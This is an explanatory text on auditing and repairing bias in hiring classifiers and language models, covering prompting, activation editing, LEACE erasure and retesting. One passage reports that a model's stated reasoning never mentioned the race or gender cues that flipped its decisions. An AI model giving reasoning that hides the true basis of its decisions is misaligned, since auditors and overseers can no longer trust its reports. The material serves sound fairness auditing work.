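### Instructions in the prompt

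If the classifier is a language model, its user can tell it to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this on hiring decisions. They took 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The main results are averages over the four instructions.

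In a simple setting, the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. When biases appeared, they always favoured Black and female candidates.

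Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial bias, but the bias came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting them made little difference. Reading the models' reasoning didn't help either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped for 63 résumés, but its reasoning about them never mentioned race or gender.

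Prompting also had mixed results in research from 2026. *ImplicitBBQ* tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question only hints at a person's group. In open-weight models, a safety instruction reduced the average bias score from 0.31 to 0.13, and a few worked examples reduced it to 0.06, though the examples did little to reduce caste bias. The improvement may not carry over to hiring, because the right answer to these ambiguous questions is "unknown", which an employer choosing between candidates can't use. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking models for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some.

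In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using a prompt that did not mention bias. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant race or gender gap in tens of thousands of pairs. Several other models favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, or female names, by up to 5.8. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is encouraging, but the prompt gave only basic facts about each job, such as the company's name and the location. It didn't describe the company's culture or tell the models to be highly selective. The prompts that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks' study did one or both. An employer should repeat the test with the full prompt it intends to use.

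### Editing the network's activity

An organisation that runs the model itself can edit the network's activity while it processes an input. The activity in one layer is a list of numbers, a. Suppose that v is the concept's direction in that layer, scaled to length 1. The edit is

a′ = a − (v·a − t)v,

where v·a is the strength of the concept in this input and t is the strength it should have. For a = (3, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and t = 1, the strength is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. The edit subtracts 2.4 × v = (1.44, 1.92), which leaves (1.56, 0.08) with a strength of exactly 1. Every input now has the same strength along v, so later layers can't use that direction to tell inputs apart.

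P-ClArC sets t to the concept's average strength in examples without it. A photograph of a mole beside a ruler, for example, is given the average ruler strength of photographs without one. Delzer and Bender explain that this edit needs no retraining if the classifier already judges inputs without the shortcut correctly. In their tests, average group accuracy rose on all nine datasets, and the mean across datasets rose from 64.7% to 75.2%. However, they also retrained the later layers after the edit, so the edit alone might have achieved less.

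P-ClArC applies its edit to every input, including those without the concept. If the direction for rulers overlaps with the one for irregular outlines, the edit also removes some information about outlines. A concept that is a shortcut for one class may also be real evidence for another, and the edit removes it for both.

Karvonen and Marks applied the same kind of edit for race and gender in every layer, setting t halfway between the two groups' averages. They found the directions using a separate synthetic dataset, so the hiring test also checked whether the directions worked on new data. In four open-weight models, the edit reduced bias in the realistic settings to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or mostly white college, a clue that masking names would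 have left in place.

To see whether the edit damaged the models' abilities, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The choice of t mattered because, in early trials, removing the directions completely instead of setting them to the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings without bias, the midpoint edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Neither this figure nor MMLU measures whether the edited models still chose the best candidates. Karvonen and Marks couldn't test the edit on the commercial models because outsiders can't access those models' internal activity.

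### Erasing a concept completely

A single direction may not hold everything that a network represents about a concept. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name with a mathematical guarantee. It replaces the activity x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activity. W rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the average activity the same for inputs with and without the concept. The paper proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear model can predict the concept better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. LEACE also changes the activity as little as any edit of this type can.

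The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear models. Suppose one number in the activity is always 0 for men and either −1 or 1, equally often, for women. The average is 0 for both groups, so a linear model trained in the usual way learns nothing from this number. But a nonlinear model can identify every woman by checking whether the number differs from 0, and the later layers of a neural network can learn this check.

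*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can use the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis. The researchers used LEACE to erase the tube from a foundation model's representations of the images, then trained new classifiers on the result. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A nonlinear classifier that was also given the diagnosis still detected tubes with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the erasure.

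The erasure also harmed the diagnosis. A linear classifier's score for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Before the erasure, the classifier detected collapsed lungs more easily in patients with a tube than in patients without one, and afterwards the reverse was true. Because tubes and collapsed lungs go together, removing everything that correlated with tubes also removed signs of the disease. He and colleagues then erased only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. This raised the score to 0.865 and hid the tubes about as well as LEACE had.

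*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that concept erasure doesn't guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can create false confidence.

### Finding what to remove from the classifier's mistakes

These edits require someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for suspicious concepts in an image classifier's mistakes instead. They need access to the network's activity and a set of images with correct class labels, but no concept labels. The method has four steps:

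1. For each class, break down the activity in a late layer into a small number of recurring components. For waterbirds, one component might represent feathers and another open water.
2. For each misclassified image, calculate how the activity would have to change to move the output towards the correct class.
3. Give a component a high score if this change tends to switch it on in images of the class that the classifier missed, and off in images that it wrongly assigned to the class.
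4. Remove the components with high scores from the activity for every new image.

The waterbirds that the classifier misses usually have all the features of a waterbird but no water behind them. If adding "water" would correct the mistake, the classifier probably relies on water.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last column is a control in which the researchers removed the same number of components at random.

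| Task | Before | High-scoring components removed | Random components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| Blond hair | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Coloured digits | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |

The repair helped with the birds and the portraits, although retraining methods have reached about 90% on both tasks. On the coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut, it lowered the worst group's accuracy. Vitry and colleagues also tried the digits with two other sets of labelled images, but the repair didn't help that group with either set, and its accuracy was 15.0% and 30.4%.

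The removed components did correlate with colour, so the diagnosis was not at fault. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were so entangled in this network that removing one also removed part of the other. When they applied the method to a network that had learned no colour bias, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.4% in one test. If an audit wrongly reports bias, the repair can therefore damage a sound classifier.

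### Checking the repair

After any repair, including retraining, the auditor should measure the concept's effect again on new inputs. As with the repair for pale skin, the edits should come from a different generator or, for text, from a different language model with different wording.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect has gone. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 pairs, 9% of the decisions flip, and the flips cancel out exactly. The estimated effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval still extends about 1.9 percentage points on either side. Reducing that to 1 point on either side takes about 3,500 pairs. The organisation should decide beforehand how large an effect it would tolerate, and accept the repair only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

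The auditor should also retest the other concepts, because removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Suppose the earlier classifier labels a mole malignant if the photograph shows a ruler or an ink mark, and benign otherwise. If half the photographs show a ruler, ink makes a difference only in the other half, so its effect is 0.5. If the clinic masks all the rulers, ink decides every case and its effect rises to 1. Retraining can have a similar result. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues trained classifiers on images with several shortcuts and found that methods for reducing reliance on one often increased reliance on another.

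Retesting should cover more concepts than those the repair targeted. Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of language models before and after the training that adapts them to human preferences. This training made the hiring advantage of female and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. The training wasn't designed to repair hiring bias, so this doesn't show that bias moved from one group to another. But an audit that tested only race and sex would have missed the increase in the disability penalty.

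A concept's effect can shrink while the classifier's errors become more unequal between groups, so the auditor needs each group's accuracy and error rates, measured against trustworthy labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) compares groups of users on question-and-answer websites by their true-positive rates, the share of positive cases a model recognises. With one language model, an erasure method narrowed the gap between groups from 4.5 to 2.6 points on Stack Overflow data but widened it from 6.0 to 7.3 points on Super User data, so testing only on Stack Overflow would have given a misleading expectation for Super User.

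To look for remaining proxies, the auditor can train a separate model to predict the protected attribute from the masked inputs or edited activity. If it succeeds, proxies remain, though the classifier may not use them. The auditor can check whether it does by changing likely proxies, such as colleges or hobbies, and measuring how the classifier's decisions change. The prediction test needs new data and should include a nonlinear model. He and colleagues point out that a linear model trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE always scores exactly 0.5, so that score doesn't show whether the attribute can be predicted from new inputs.

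A repaired model can also become biased again. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave open-weight language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. Approval rates were equal, but the names still produced different activity inside the models. Scaling up this difference and adding it back in a sensitive layer reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds. This intervention is artificial, so it doesn't show that the names affect decisions in normal use. However, adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer made a model consistently biased. So did rewording the prompt, even when the new wording didn't ask for biased decisions. The organisation should therefore repeat the audit whenever someone updates or fine-tunes the model or changes the prompt.
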